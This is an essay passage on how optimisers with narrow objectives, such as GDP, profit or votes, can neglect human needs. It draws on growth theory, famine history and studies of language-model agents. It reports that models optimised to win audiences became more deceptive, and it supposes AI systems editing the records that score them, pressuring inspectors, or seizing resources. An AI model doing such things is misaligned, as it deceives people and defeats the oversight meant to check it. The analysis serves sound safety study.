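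Phelps (1961) told this as a fable in *The golden rule of accumulation*. In the retelling on the HET Website, a reference site on the history of economics, Oiko Nomos wins a prize in the kingdom of Solovia for working out the best saving rate. The rule takes its name from "do unto others as you would have them do unto you", because each generation saves the share of its income that it would want earlier generations to have saved. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Edmund Phelps's Contributions to Macroeconomics* (2006), saving should equal capital's share of national income, which is one-third in its example. Equivalently, the return on capital after depreciation should equal the growth rate of output, a version Maurice Allais had published earlier. Several other economists reached the golden rule at about the same time as Phelps.

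Saving more than this benefits no generation. If a country in the example cut its saving rate from 50 per cent to a third, consumption would jump from 1.12 to 1.49. It would then decline towards 1.22 as the capital stock shrank, but stay above its old level. Phelps proved in 1965 that such oversaving is wasteful no matter how people's wellbeing depends on their consumption.

Raising a low saving rate is harder to justify. If the country went from saving 20 per cent to saving a third, consumption would fall from 1.13 to 0.94 before it climbed to 1.22, so the people who made the change would consume less and their descendants would consume more. The golden rule is therefore more useful as an upper limit than as a target. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that saving rates under the rule were about the same as those in the United States, so the rule didn't show that real economies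 were saving far too much.

Output includes consumption, so the objective of the planner who saves everything includes it too. A loaf and a machine of the same price add equally to this year's output, but the machine also adds to output in later years, so a planner who cares only about long-run output would always choose the machine. This would raise the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, which in this model depends on population and technology.

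The extreme case is also obviously unrealistic, because the workers produce more than ever while eating nothing. A planner who accounted for hunger would have to feed them to keep the factories running.

### Von Neumann's expanding economy

The mathematician John von Neumann (1945), in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, included workers' needs in production itself. He first presented the model at Princeton in 1932. In it, an economy has a list of possible production processes, each of which turns fixed amounts of some goods into fixed amounts of others. Workers consume only the "necessities of life", which count as an input alongside raw materials. Everything left over goes back into production. For each good, the amounts used and produced must satisfy:

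α × (total amount used) ≤ total amount produced

Here α is the factor by which the whole economy grows in each period. Von Neumann proved that a competitive economy of this kind grows at the fastest rate its technology allows, and that the interest factor equals α. Any process that would make a loss at the going prices and interest rate closes down.

Suppose a farm produces only corn, and 10 tonnes of seed and 10 tonnes of food for the workers produce a harvest of 24 tonnes. This economy can grow by a factor of 24/20, or 20 per cent a year. If the workers ate 12 tonnes instead, growth would fall to 9 per cent. The fastest growth therefore requires that workers receive only what they need to keep working.

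Now suppose someone invents a machine that does all the work and runs on 4 tonnes of corn as fuel. The machine farm turns 14 tonnes into 24 and grows by 71 per cent a year. At that rate of interest, a farm with human workers would have to harvest more than 34 tonnes to cover its 20 tonnes of inputs. It makes a loss and closes, and none of the processes still in use includes food for people.

Von Neumann doesn't discuss this case. It is an inference from his rules, and it requires processes that run without any labour. Economists who built on his work often ruled such processes out. HET Website's *Von Neumann System with Consumption* describes Michio Morishima's 1960 version, in which every process needs labour and wages are a separate cost. *Golden Rule in Growth Models* lists a similar requirement, that an economy without labour produces nothing, among the conditions under which Phelps showed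 that a golden rule always exists. These assumptions were natural for the economies these economists were describing, but they would be false in an economy where machines could do everything.

Von Neumann also assumed that labour and natural resources such as land can expand without limit. *Von Neumann, the Classical Economists and Arrow–Debreu* (Kurz and Salvadori, 2004) traces both this assumption and his treatment of wages to the classical economists. In 1814, David Ricardo wrote to Thomas Malthus that profits would never fall if every increase in capital could "tack a piece of fresh fertile land to our Island". If land were unlimited, the stock of machines could grow without taking anyone's fields. Growing food for people who didn't work would not serve the objective of growth, but they could still farm for themselves. Competition for land would endanger them once new land ran out.

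### Needs that help production

The workers in von Neumann's model eat because production depends on them. An omitted need is safer whenever meeting it helps the optimiser achieve its objective. Suppose the optimiser again divides 100 units between machines and food, but now maximises output, which depends on both:

output = m^(1−a) × f^a

The number *a* measures how much food contributes to output by keeping workers productive. Output is highest when the share of the resource that the optimiser puts into food equals *a*.

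| Contribution of food to output (a) | Food provided | People's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 7.8 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 0 | 0 | no lower limit |

When food and machines contribute equally, the optimiser happens to choose the division that is best for people, although its objective does not include their wellbeing. This match depends on the technology, so someone who saw only that result could reasonably mistake the objective for a good one. As machines take over more of the work, the same objective leads to less food, even though people need as much as before.

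Protection that depends on being useful also covers some people better than others. A ministry maximising output would vaccinate workers to reduce sick leave, but wouldn't have that reason to vaccinate retired people.

Prices can protect people who don't work. GDP counts food at its market price, so if food becomes scarce and hungry people bid up its price, growing it adds more to GDP. A system told to maximise GDP would then have a reason to produce food for anyone who could pay. The machine-building optimiser lacks this reason because its objective gives no weight to what people will pay. But prices protect people only as far as their incomes allow, and most working-age people get their income mainly from their jobs.

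### Protected minimums

Another defence is to set a minimum that the optimiser can't go below, and even a rough one can prevent most of the loss. If a law reserved 20 of the 100 units for food, an optimiser maximising machines would stop at 80, and people's utility would be 7.4, a little below the best possible 7.8 and well above the 6.8 they had with only ten machines. In the ranking example, keeping diversity and community wellbeing at 3 or above would raise the final total from 14.1 to 18.8.

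A minimum for food does nothing for water, though, so somebody has to know everything that needs protecting. The optimiser would also meet each minimum using as few resources as possible. If the rule specified calories, people would get whichever calories took the fewest resources to provide. A lower minimum would allow a higher score, so an optimiser able to influence the rule, or the inspectors who enforce it, would have a reason to do so. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that holding every omitted attribute at its present level would avoid the problem in their model, but they admit this is hard when nobody has a full list.

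### Needs that don't compete

Theorem 1 also depends on a shared resource. If machines needed nothing that farms used, including land, an optimiser could build as many machines as possible without reducing the food supply. Many valuable things, such as friends joking with each other, seem not to compete with production for resources.

An optimiser can sometimes increase its objective without taking resources from anything else, because some resources are idle. Suppose the ranking system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and wellbeing at 5. The squares add up to only 52, so the optimiser can raise revenue and engagement to 5 without lowering the other two, and the total rises from 12 to 20. An economy with empty land and unemployed workers can likewise grow without taking resources from people. Once everything is in use, pursuing the same objective starts to take resources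 from them.

Whether two needs compete also depends on what the optimiser can do. Food and motor fuel hardly competed for farmland until companies began turning maize into ethanol on a large scale. A more capable optimiser would find more ways to convert one resource into another, so needs that look separate today might come to compete. Nearly everything people do takes some energy and space, which such an optimiser could use for something else.

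### A larger pool of resources

Making the economy richer does not by itself ensure that people are fed, because Theorem 1 holds however much of the resource there is. If the optimiser has a million units to divide instead of 100, it builds a million machines and still leaves no food. Reserving 1 per cent of the larger pool for food would provide 10,000 units, a hundred times the entire original pool.

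People sometimes gain from a larger pool of resources even when they get no share of it. If the limit in the ranking example rose from 100 to 400, the optimiser would end with revenue and engagement at about 14.1 each. The total would be 28.3, more than the 20 possible before, although diversity and wellbeing would still be zero. The total rises because the example treats the attributes as substitutes, so enough revenue can make up for having no community wellbeing. That assumption fails for necessities such as food, which no number of machines can replace.

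Abundance would help if the objective could be fully satisfied. An optimiser told to build 80 machines, each using one unit of resources, would leave 20 units unused in a pool of 100 and 999,920 in a pool of a million. But GDP can always go higher, so an optimiser told to maximise it would have no point at which to stop using more resources.

If an objective has no upper limit, a larger supply of resources mainly delays the conflict. Suppose machines occupy 1 per cent of the available land and the area they need doubles every ten years. They would fill all of it in about 66 years. Ten times as much land would last about 100 years, only about 33 years longer.

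## States and AI agents given output targets

Governments have set output targets for whole countries, and researchers have given language models goals such as profit, sales and votes. These efforts can go wrong because of a bad target, false information, or force that stops people from protecting themselves. The cause matters for predictions about AI because a more capable system would probably have better information than a human planner, which would prevent some disasters but wouldn't correct a bad target.

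### Famine in the Great Leap Forward

In 1958, Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China rapidly. Officials moved workers and land from farming to projects such as steelmaking. The state already controlled the production and distribution of food, and each year it set targets for how much grain every province would grow and hand over. In 1959, grain production per person fell by 15 per cent, and the famine lasted until 1961. Ansley Coale estimated that 16.5 million people died, Judith Banister estimated 30 million, and Frank Dikötter estimated 45 million.

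*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) argues that the countryside had enough food to prevent mass starvation even after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest. The remaining food provided rural people with an average of about 2,329 calories each a day. The paper estimates that people needed 804 to stay alive and 1,871 for heavy work and healthy child development. To reduce the average to the survival level, the state would have had to take 73 per cent of the harvest, three to four times the share in the official figures.

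If the average was that high, people starved because some places had far less food than others. In ordinary years, a province's death rate had little to do with how much grain it grew per person. In the first two years of the famine, death rates were higher in the provinces that grew more per person. Lost purchasing power contributed to some other famines, but it can't easily explain this pattern because it should hit unproductive regions hardest.

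False figures could have created the pattern if officials exaggerated harvests most in the places where people were starving. Meng and colleagues therefore estimated each province's harvest from its weather, land, suitability for grain and rural population. They also used the 1990 census to count the survivors born in each year in 511 counties. Both checks supported the original finding.

### How productive regions starved

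The state tried to take all the grain that villagers didn't need for food and seed, so it took a larger share from productive regions. It set each quota in advance, usually based on harvests at least two years old, and collected it even if the new harvest fell short.

Meng and colleagues illustrate the result with two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of food. The government expects a poor harvest one year in five. It sets fixed quotas that give each place about 134 tons on average.

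| | Normal harvest | Poor harvest | Quota | Food in a normal year | Food in a poor year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 250 | 200 | 106 | 144 | 94 |
| Region B | 170 | 136 | 29 | 141 | 107 |
| City | 0 | 0 | receives 134 | 134 | 134 |

In a poor year, region A grows the most food but has the least to eat. The total harvest is 336 tons, or 112 tons for each of the three places. A government with the same aim could have fed everyone if it had known the size of the harvest and adjusted the quotas.

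Exaggerated reports make the shortage worse. Suppose officials in region A persuade the government to expect an average harvest of 260 tons when the true average is 240. The same rule then takes 119 tons from the region, which leaves it with 81 in a poor year. Local leaders did exaggerate, to win promotion or because their superiors pressed them to meet targets. The central government later blamed the local leaders for the famine.

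But local leaders had also often underreported harvests to keep grain for their villages or themselves. A quota that didn't depend on their latest report gave them less reason to lie in either direction. Meng and colleagues suggest that this was one advantage of the rigid system for the central government. However, the system also prevented the government from responding to honest reports of a bad harvest.

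The government had also damaged its own sources of information. A purge in 1957 removed many of the statisticians who would have projected the 1959 harvest. The small committee that made nearly all decisions about grain had met twice a week, but Mao cut its meetings to six a year. He and his followers refused to believe reports of low production. In July 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned that famine was possible, but the government ignored the warning when it collected that autumn's grain.

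### Rival explanations of the famine

Meng and colleagues estimate that the rigid quotas account for 32 to 43 per cent of the famine deaths. They compared deaths in provinces where the harvest fell short of expectations with deaths where it didn't, and assumed that flexible quotas would have removed the difference. The calculation is rough, partly because they had to reconstruct how large a harvest the government had expected.

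The government blamed bad weather. Other researchers have blamed ambitious provincial leaders, a bias towards feeding cities, commitments to export grain, and waste in communal kitchens. According to Meng and colleagues, Kung and Chen attribute about 16 per cent of the deaths to political radicalism.

These explanations can all be partly right. Meng and colleagues found that provincial leaders' zeal for the Great Leap Forward explained very little of the difference in deaths between provinces. But comparing provinces can't reveal the effect of anything that harmed them all equally, such as the central leadership's refusal to believe bad news.

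The planners intended to leave villagers enough food to work, but bad information led them to take too much. Coercion made the mistake deadly because the government had banned private grain stores and food markets and stopped villagers from moving away. When it relaxed some of these rules in 1960, people could grow sweet potatoes for themselves and sometimes buy food on the black market, which helped some of them survive until the next harvest.

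The push for industrial output also took workers and land away from farming, which contributed to the poor harvests, and the state exported grain to pay for industrial equipment. An AI planner with up-to-date harvest figures could have avoided the mistake in the two-region example. But if its objective were industrial output, it could use the same figures to work out how little food would keep the workers productive.

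### Growth that exists only on paper

A government can also meet a growth target by changing the figures. Martinez (2022) looked for this in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* by comparing 184 countries' reported GDP with the light that satellites recorded at night between 1992 and 2013. Places usually get brighter as their economies grow, and governments can't easily fake the light.

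If night-time light increases by the same percentage in a democracy and an autocracy, reported GDP should rise by about the same percentage in both. Martinez found that it rises more in autocracies, and estimated that they overstate annual growth by about 35 per cent. An autocracy whose economy really grew by 2 per cent a year would report 2.7 per cent. After 21 years, it would report total growth of 75 per cent, when the true figure was 52 per cent.

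The correction changes which political systems seem to produce growth. According to the Harris School of Public Policy's interview with Martinez, *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, democracies make up five of the 20 fastest-growing economies in the official figures and ten after the correction.

Light might relate to output differently in autocracies for reasons other than exaggeration, such as a different mix of industries. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (April 2018), reports that economic structure, statistical capacity, urbanisation and electrification don't explain the gap. The gap also widens when governments have more reason to exaggerate, such as in years of low growth, before elections and after a country becomes ineligible for foreign aid, and differences in how economies use light would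 be unlikely to produce that pattern.

*Lost in Translation?*, a critical review of economists' use of night-time light, describes the coarse resolution and measurement errors of DMSP satellite images, the kind Martinez used. Purely random errors would weaken the measured link between light and GDP everywhere, so they could produce his result only if they were worse in democracies. Such errors are a better reason to distrust the estimate for a single country than to dismiss the average.

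Democracies may overstate growth too, in which case Martinez's 35 per cent measures only how much more autocracies overstate it. Chan and co-authors, who also used night-time light, found that democratic governments that overstate growth tend to gain support afterwards. An overstatement of about 1 per cent was associated with a 0.5 per cent increase in the number of people intending to vote for the government.

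The Becker Friedman Institute's research summary, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, attributes the difference to autocracies' lack of checks and balances. It gives the extreme example of the Soviet Union, which executed the civil servants in charge of its 1937 census because the results were unsatisfactory. The remaining statisticians had a strong reason to report what the leadership wanted.

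This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, and it takes little skill at running an economy. The target fails because the people judged by it control the measurement. An AI system that could edit the records used to score it could raise its score the same way, however sensible its target was.

### Agents running a business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from the company Andon Labs, tests how well a language-model agent can run one simulated vending machine over a long period. The agent orders stock from suppliers, sets prices and pays a daily fee, and its score depends on how much money it makes.

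Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, managed the machine well in its best run. In its shortest run, it failed to stock the machine and searched for a support team that didn't exist. It then declared the business closed, stopped operating the machine and sent urgent emails protesting the continuing fees. None of this made money, so the run is evidence of confusion rather than excessive pursuit of profit.

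*AutoVend* (2026) sets a harder task, in which an agent manages a network of vending machines supplied from a shared warehouse. The agent can't sell stock until it is in a machine, and each restocking visit costs money. Four of the five language-model agents tested did worse than a simple program that followed fixed rules for controlling stock.

These agents were too unreliable for their failures to show much about the dangers of maximising profit. An agent that can't keep its machines stocked may seem harmless only because it is bad at business. A bank balance is still a risky target for a better agent, because a dollar from an overcharged customer adds as much to it as a dollar from a satisfied one.

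### Competing for customers, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025) give a clearer case of a bad target in *Moloch's Bargain*. They optimised language models to win over simulated audiences when selling products, running for election or posting on social media. The models became better at this but also produced more misleading or harmful content.

| Goal | Competitive gain | What increased alongside it |
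|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Votes | 4.9% gain in vote share | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Attention | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The models behaved this way even when explicitly instructed to stay truthful. As with GPT-4o's flattery, the optimisation rewarded approval, which doesn't depend only on honesty. More accurate sales figures or vote counts wouldn't help, because the models were succeeding at what the researchers rewarded.

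Competition makes the problem harder to fix, because a seller who gives up deceptive advertising may lose customers to rivals who keep using it. El and Zou call trading alignment for competitive success "Moloch's Bargain".

The percentages are relative increases, so they can make a rare problem sound common. If 2 posts in 100 originally contained disinformation, a 188.6 per cent increase would bring the number to just under 6. The audiences were also simulated. Real customers who discover they were deceived can return the product, sue the seller or warn their friends, which would make deception less profitable.

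Greater capability alone wouldn't remove this danger. A more persuasive model might sell more by describing good products well, or by deceiving people in ways they were less likely to notice. Which it learned would depend on what its developers rewarded and how well they could detect deception.

### Balancing several needs

A designer could instead give a system several objectives and specify how much of each is enough. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether two small language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could handle such objectives in simple text simulations. They ran each model ten times for 100 steps, giving it a separate score for each objective after every step.

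In one simulation, the model harvests a renewable resource. If P is the stock and h is the harvest, the stock at the next step is:

next stock = (P − h + 1)^1.1, up to a maximum of 20

A model that takes everything will have only 1 unit to harvest at the next step, while one that lets the stock reach 20 can take 5 units every time without reducing it. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much and slow the regrowth. GPT-4o mini tended to let the stock recover but then take too little. At the end of one run, it was still cycling through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 even though the stock was full.

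Another simulation is based on how living things keep their bodies in balance. The model has to keep two levels close to a target of 100 while random changes push them up and down. It gains a point for each unit it consumes, and consuming raises one of the levels. But if a level is more than 10 away from its target, the model loses 10 points for each unit of the difference.

Both models controlled one level well. When they had to control two, both sometimes drove one level far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept increasing its consumption until one level was almost 11,000 above the target. In a single step near the end, it gained 325 points for consumption and lost more than 100,000 for the excess.

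The models also struggled to divide 10 units a step between two goods with diminishing returns. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a fairly even split but gave everything to one good for the last 90 steps. The totals started at 110 and 120 and ended at 1,076 and 154. Under the simulation's scoring rules, this harvest was worth about 254 points, compared with about 337 for equal totals. The penalties for imbalance came to more than 21,000 points. Telling the models they needed to balance the goods improved their performance but didn't eliminate the failures.

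The models in these runs behaved like the runaway optimisers in arguments about future AI, but this behaviour lost them points. The targets were sound and the feedback was accurate, so a competent optimiser would have kept the goods in balance. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying their own earlier actions, or adding up rewards as if more of one could make up for less of another. They leave open which explanation is right.

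It is also unclear how common the failures were, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose present selected examples instead of overall failure rates. They identified the failures partly by reading the runs, and the models completed some runs without problems. More capable models might make fewer of these mistakes, but they might also get better at the deception that El and Zou's targets rewarded.

### A tax planner rewarded for equality

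Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, included something besides output in the objective from the start. They trained an AI planner to set income taxes in a simulated economy. The workers were also AI agents, which gathered materials, traded them and built houses, and learned to change their behaviour when taxes changed. The planner's reward was:

productivity × equality

Productivity is the total income of all workers. Equality is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one worker has everything.

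The researchers compared the planner with a free market without taxes, a version of the US federal tax schedule and a schedule based on a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Compared with the free market, the planner raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent, so the product of the two rose by about 31 per cent. On this measure, the planner scored 16 per cent higher than the Saez schedule, the best of the alternatives.

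All the tax schedules reduced productivity, and the AI planner's reduced it least. If the reward had been productivity alone, it would have omitted equality, and the free market would have scored higher than any of the schedules. The planner redistributed income because the researchers had decided that equality mattered and found a way to measure it.

Multiplying total income by equality doesn't guarantee that everyone has enough. If three workers have 40 each and a fourth has nothing, total income is 120 and equality is two-thirds, so the score is 80. If all four had 19, the score would be 76, so a planner maximizing the score would choose the first outcome and leave the fourth worker with nothing.

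The simulation avoids this problem partly by leaving out the people most likely to face it, namely children, pensioners and people too ill to work. It also has no firms, public services or elections, and the planner's reward doesn't include health or free time.

The planner's position was also unusually safe because it could change only tax rates and it worked with workers' true incomes, which they couldn't hide. China's planners had far more power over people's lives and far worse information about them.

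## When production no longer depends on people

An economy can grow while some of its people lose the means to live. Most people pay for food, housing and heating by working, so what they can afford depends on what others will pay for their work and on who else wants the same goods. Economists studied this problem in famines, and some later applied similar reasoning to machines that could do most human work.

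### Famine as a loss of entitlement

Sen (1977), in *Starvation and Exchange Entitlements*, explained famine by asking what each person was able to obtain, instead of how much food there was. Everyone has an endowment, which is what they own, including their ability to work. Their exchange entitlement is the set of all the combinations of goods they could get with it by growing things, trading, working for wages or claiming state support. A person starves if none of those combinations contains enough food. For a labourer without land, the calculation is simple:

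food = days of work × daily wage ÷ price of food

Any of these can change while the harvest stays the same. Sen used "entitlement" in a legal sense, not a moral one. A labourer who can't afford rice has no entitlement to it, even if the merchant next door has a full warehouse.

Sen's main example was Bengal in 1943, where famine killed two to three million people. Bengal was part of British India and close to the front with Japan. The government spent heavily on troops, airfields and war industries, much of it with newly created money. In Calcutta, the wholesale price of rice rose from about 14 rupees a maund (37 kilograms) in December 1942 to 37 rupees the following August. Farm wages lagged far behind. Subsidised food largely protected the people of Calcutta, and many of those who died in its streets had come from the countryside looking for food.

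An example shows how this can happen without a fall in supply. Suppose 50 rural and 50 urban households each earn 1 rupee a day and spend it all on food, and 100 meals are for sale. Each meal costs 1 rupee and every household gets one. War work then triples urban incomes. Together, the households now have 200 rupees to spend on the same 100 meals, so the price doubles. Each urban household can now buy one and a half meals, and each rural household only half a meal. Total output has risen because of the war work.

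### How much food Bengal had

Sen estimated that Bengal's food supply in 1943 was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Osmani's *The Entitlement Approach to Famine* recounts how this estimate challenged the popular belief that famine means a shortage of food.

Critics think the shortage was real. A cyclone and a fungal disease had damaged the rice crop of late 1942, and Japan's conquest of Burma had cut off imports. Harvest statistics were unreliable, so the recorded 5 per cent shortfall could have been much larger. In *Professor Sen's explanations examined*, part of his critique, Peter Bowbrick asks why wartime inflation would have caused famine only in Bengal, and why it would have stopped once farmers harvested the next crop. He also doubts that good wages for a few hundred thousand factory workers could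 have multiplied the grain price for 60 million people by between four and 20. The same cyclone hit a neighbouring part of Orissa, which also suffered a famine, and lost crops explain that famine more easily than spending in Calcutta does.

These are serious objections to Sen's account of why the price rose. They weaken the idea of entitlement less, because even a large shortfall doesn't determine who goes hungry. Calcutta's factory workers grew no rice but still ate. Labourers who lived among the rice fields starved because they had only their work to sell, and their wages no longer bought enough food.

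### People and machines as users of resources

The economist Anton Korinek asks what happens if people have to compete with machines for resources, as rural labourers in Bengal competed with other people for food. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018), he notes that economists normally treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects in which people invest. He instead describes both as absorbing resources to maintain themselves, improve or multiply, and as supplying work. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he told the Darden School of Business, "but the basic economic function is the same."

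In his model, output depends on human work, machine work and something nobody can make more of, such as land or energy:

Y = F(AʰLʰ, AᵐLᵐ, T)

Lʰ and Lᵐ are the amounts of human and machine work, Aʰ and Aᵐ are their productivity, and T is the fixed resource. People and machines absorb all the output between them:

Xʰ + Xᵐ = Y

Korinek then considers every combination of human and machine populations that the economy could sustain. If machines aren't very productive, supporting more of them means supporting fewer people. If they are more productive, they can support themselves and more people, which is roughly how tractors and fertiliser plants have worked so far. But people won't necessarily receive the surplus, because it goes to whoever commands resources. Machines could gain command of more resources through the market, by being more productive or more patient, or outside it, through superior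 intelligence or force. Korinek gives computer viruses as an example of software that already takes resources without paying.

Korinek concludes that "an economy of the machines by the machines for the machines is possible". The danger to people comes from the scarcity of fixed resources such as land. Suppose a hectare can feed five people or hold solar panels that earn 10,000 dollars a year from a data centre. If the five people can pay only 400 dollars each for a year's food, the landowner earns more from the panels. The five people can be displaced without any hostility towards them, as rural labourers were by Calcutta's factory workers.

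Korinek lists some trends consistent with his model, including a falling share of income going to workers and rising programmer wages and land prices in Silicon Valley. These trends are weak evidence for the model because they also have ordinary explanations. People own the technology companies and buy most of what those companies sell.

### Whether an economy needs human customers

An economy could keep growing after automation had put everyone out of work, because firms can sell to other firms. A common objection is that firms couldn't automate everyone's job, since nobody would be left to buy their products. But GDP includes investment as well as consumption, so growth could continue if a mining company bought robots, a robot maker bought chips and a chip maker bought metal from the mine. If consumption fell from 80 to 10 and investment rose from 20 to 90, GDP would still be 100. In von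 Neumann's growth model, too, output grows without consumption rising above the workers' necessities, because everything else goes back into production.

A better version of the objection is that people invest because they want to consume eventually. If owners expected nobody ever to buy food, clothes or holidays, they would have little reason to build more factories. This is a good reason to doubt that human investors would create a machine-only economy on purpose. It doesn't apply to an automated fund told to maximise its assets, since the fund can reinvest forever. It also doesn't show that people without property would be able to buy anything, because rich owners could be the economy's only consumers.

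Firms serve whoever can pay, so people who have no other income depend on what automation does to wages.

### When automation lowers wages

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats all work as a collection of small tasks, some much harder to automate than others. Machines can do every task below a certain difficulty, and that limit rises over time. Automation pushes wages up by making the economy more productive, which raises the value of the tasks that still need people, but it also pushes wages down by crowding workers into a shrinking set of tasks.

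Workers earn more than machines as long as their work is scarce. With K units of capital, L units of labour and a share Φ of tasks automated, labour is scarce when:

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

If capital is ten times as plentiful as labour, workers lose this advantage once machines can do about 91 per cent (ten-elevenths) of all tasks. In one example, wages climb steeply until machines can do about four-fifths of tasks. Wages then fall by about 85 per cent while output keeps rising, a drop that workers could not have predicted from past wages.

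New investment can prevent the fall, because more machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. The outcome is a race between automation and investment. If some tasks always remain too hard for machines, Korinek and Suh's formulas and parameter values give these long-run results:

| Share of remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth each year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
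| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, after wages fall to the return on capital |

Faster automation is therefore good for workers up to a point. Korinek and Suh also simulate four scenarios:

- In the business-as-usual scenario, machines take over about 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, and output and wages both grow at roughly 2 per cent.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly at first and collapse before automation is complete. Output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year.
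- If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three.
- If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

"Collapse" here means that a worker ends up earning the same as a unit of capital that does the same work. With the paper's starting values, the wage falls from about 1.4 to 0.5, a drop of nearly two-thirds. The average household in the model still gets richer because it also owns the capital, but a household that owned no capital would lose most of its income.

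Two additions to the model have opposite effects on wages. If machines also speed up research, technology can improve so fast that wages start to rise quickly even after they have collapsed. But if production needs a fixed resource such as land or minerals, wages eventually fall to the return on capital even when some tasks always need people, because the resource limits how much capital is worth building. In a simulation where this resource receives 10 per cent of income and automation is no faster than usual, wages peak after about ten years. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to matter but don't model them together, so their results don't show which would be stronger.

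People might also reserve some jobs for humans. Korinek and Suh give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples of these "nostalgic jobs", and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything.

### Comparative advantage

Many economists would expect people to find paid work even if machines were better at everything. Their reason is comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 pages of code or plan 10 lessons, while a person can write one page or plan one lesson. The AI system gives up ten pages of code for every lesson it plans, but the person gives up only one. Both can gain if the person plans lessons and trades each one to the AI system for, say, five pages of code. The economics writer Noah Smith made this case in 2024, arguing that computing power will always be limited, so people will want to save it for the tasks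 where AI has the greatest advantage.

Comparative advantage is a good reason to think human work would keep some value, but it doesn't guarantee a wage people can live on. No employer will pay a person more than it would cost to have a machine do the same work, including the cost of diverting that machine from other uses. If machines become cheap to build and run, this ceiling on wages falls. If a machine could do a day of somebody's work for 3 dollars, that person could find a job at just under 3 dollars a day, but couldn't survive on it if food and rent cost 10 dollars a day.

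The standard account of gains from trade also assumes that people keep what they had before they traded. A farmer with her own field can refuse a bad price and eat her crop. Someone who rents a room and buys all their food has no such option, and if demand from automated production raises the price of land and energy, their cost of living can rise while wages fall. Cheap automation would lower the price of many other things, so a falling money wage could still buy more manufactured goods. The danger is greatest for goods that need a lot of land or energy, such as food and housing. Smith acknowledged this risk and suggested that governments could limit how much energy AI uses.

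People whose labor is no longer needed are often compared to horses. The number of horses fell after engines replaced them because their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them, even though they could still pull carts. But people differ from horses in important ways, since they can own property, vote and rebel.

### Data centres and household electricity bills

Households and AI systems already compete for electricity on a small scale. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in a 2024 report for the US Department of Energy that data centres of all kinds used 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023 and would use 6.7 to 12 per cent by 2028. According to the US Energy Information Administration, the average household price of electricity rose from 13.2 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2020 to 16.5 cents in 2024. That 25 per cent increase was only slightly larger than the rise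 in consumer prices generally.

The clearest evidence that data centres raise bills comes from PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states in the eastern and midwestern United States. PJM pays power plants to be available when demand is high. In most of its area, the price it pays rose from 29 dollars per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to 270 dollars for the following year. PJM's independent market monitor attributed 9.3 billion dollars of that year's 14.7 billion total cost to existing and expected data centres. Utilities pass much of this on to households.

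But researchers from the same Berkeley laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that electricity prices over the previous five years had tended to rise less, or even fall, in states where demand grew faster. They attributed more of the increase to other causes, such as storms, wildfires, the price of gas and the replacement of old power lines.

Both findings make sense because a grid has large fixed costs. Suppose these come to 60 million dollars a year and customers use a billion kilowatt-hours, so they pay 6 cents a kilowatt-hour towards them. A data centre then adds 200 million kilowatt-hours of demand. If the grid has spare capacity, the same costs are spread over more electricity and the charge falls to 5 cents. If the data centre requires new plants and lines that cost 30 million a year, the charge rises to 7.5 cents unless regulators make the data centre pay for them.

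Data centres can therefore make electricity cheaper or more expensive for their neighbours, depending on how scarce capacity is and who pays to expand it. This is very different from a machine economy, because households still get electricity, people use the services that data centres provide, and voters can complain to the officials who set the rules.

### Claims that don't depend on work

People can also get a share of output by owning assets. In Korinek and Suh's model, capital earns more as automation advances, so someone with enough shares or land could live well without a wage. But ownership is very uneven. According to the Federal Reserve, the poorer half of American households own about 2.5 per cent of the country's household wealth.

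Even owners of capital could become less able to afford land. Suppose people and automated funds each start with half of all wealth, and both earn 18 per cent a year. The funds reinvest everything, while people spend enough that their wealth grows by 13 per cent a year. After 50 years, people are about 450 times richer, but their share of all wealth has fallen from 50 to 10 per cent. They can buy far more manufactured goods than before, but if the price of land has risen in step with total wealth, they can afford only about a fifth as much land.

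Votes give more people a claim on output than ownership does. If automation raised output tenfold, a 10 per cent tax would bring in as much as the whole economy produces today, so a government could support everyone generously and still leave owners much richer. Korinek told the Darden School of Business that technological progress could "in principle" make everybody better off, but that the political will seemed lacking. He suggests guaranteeing people a subsistence income or reserving some property rights for them. Either would keep people alive even if their work were worth nothing, as long as the state continued to enforce it.

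### Institutions that no longer need people

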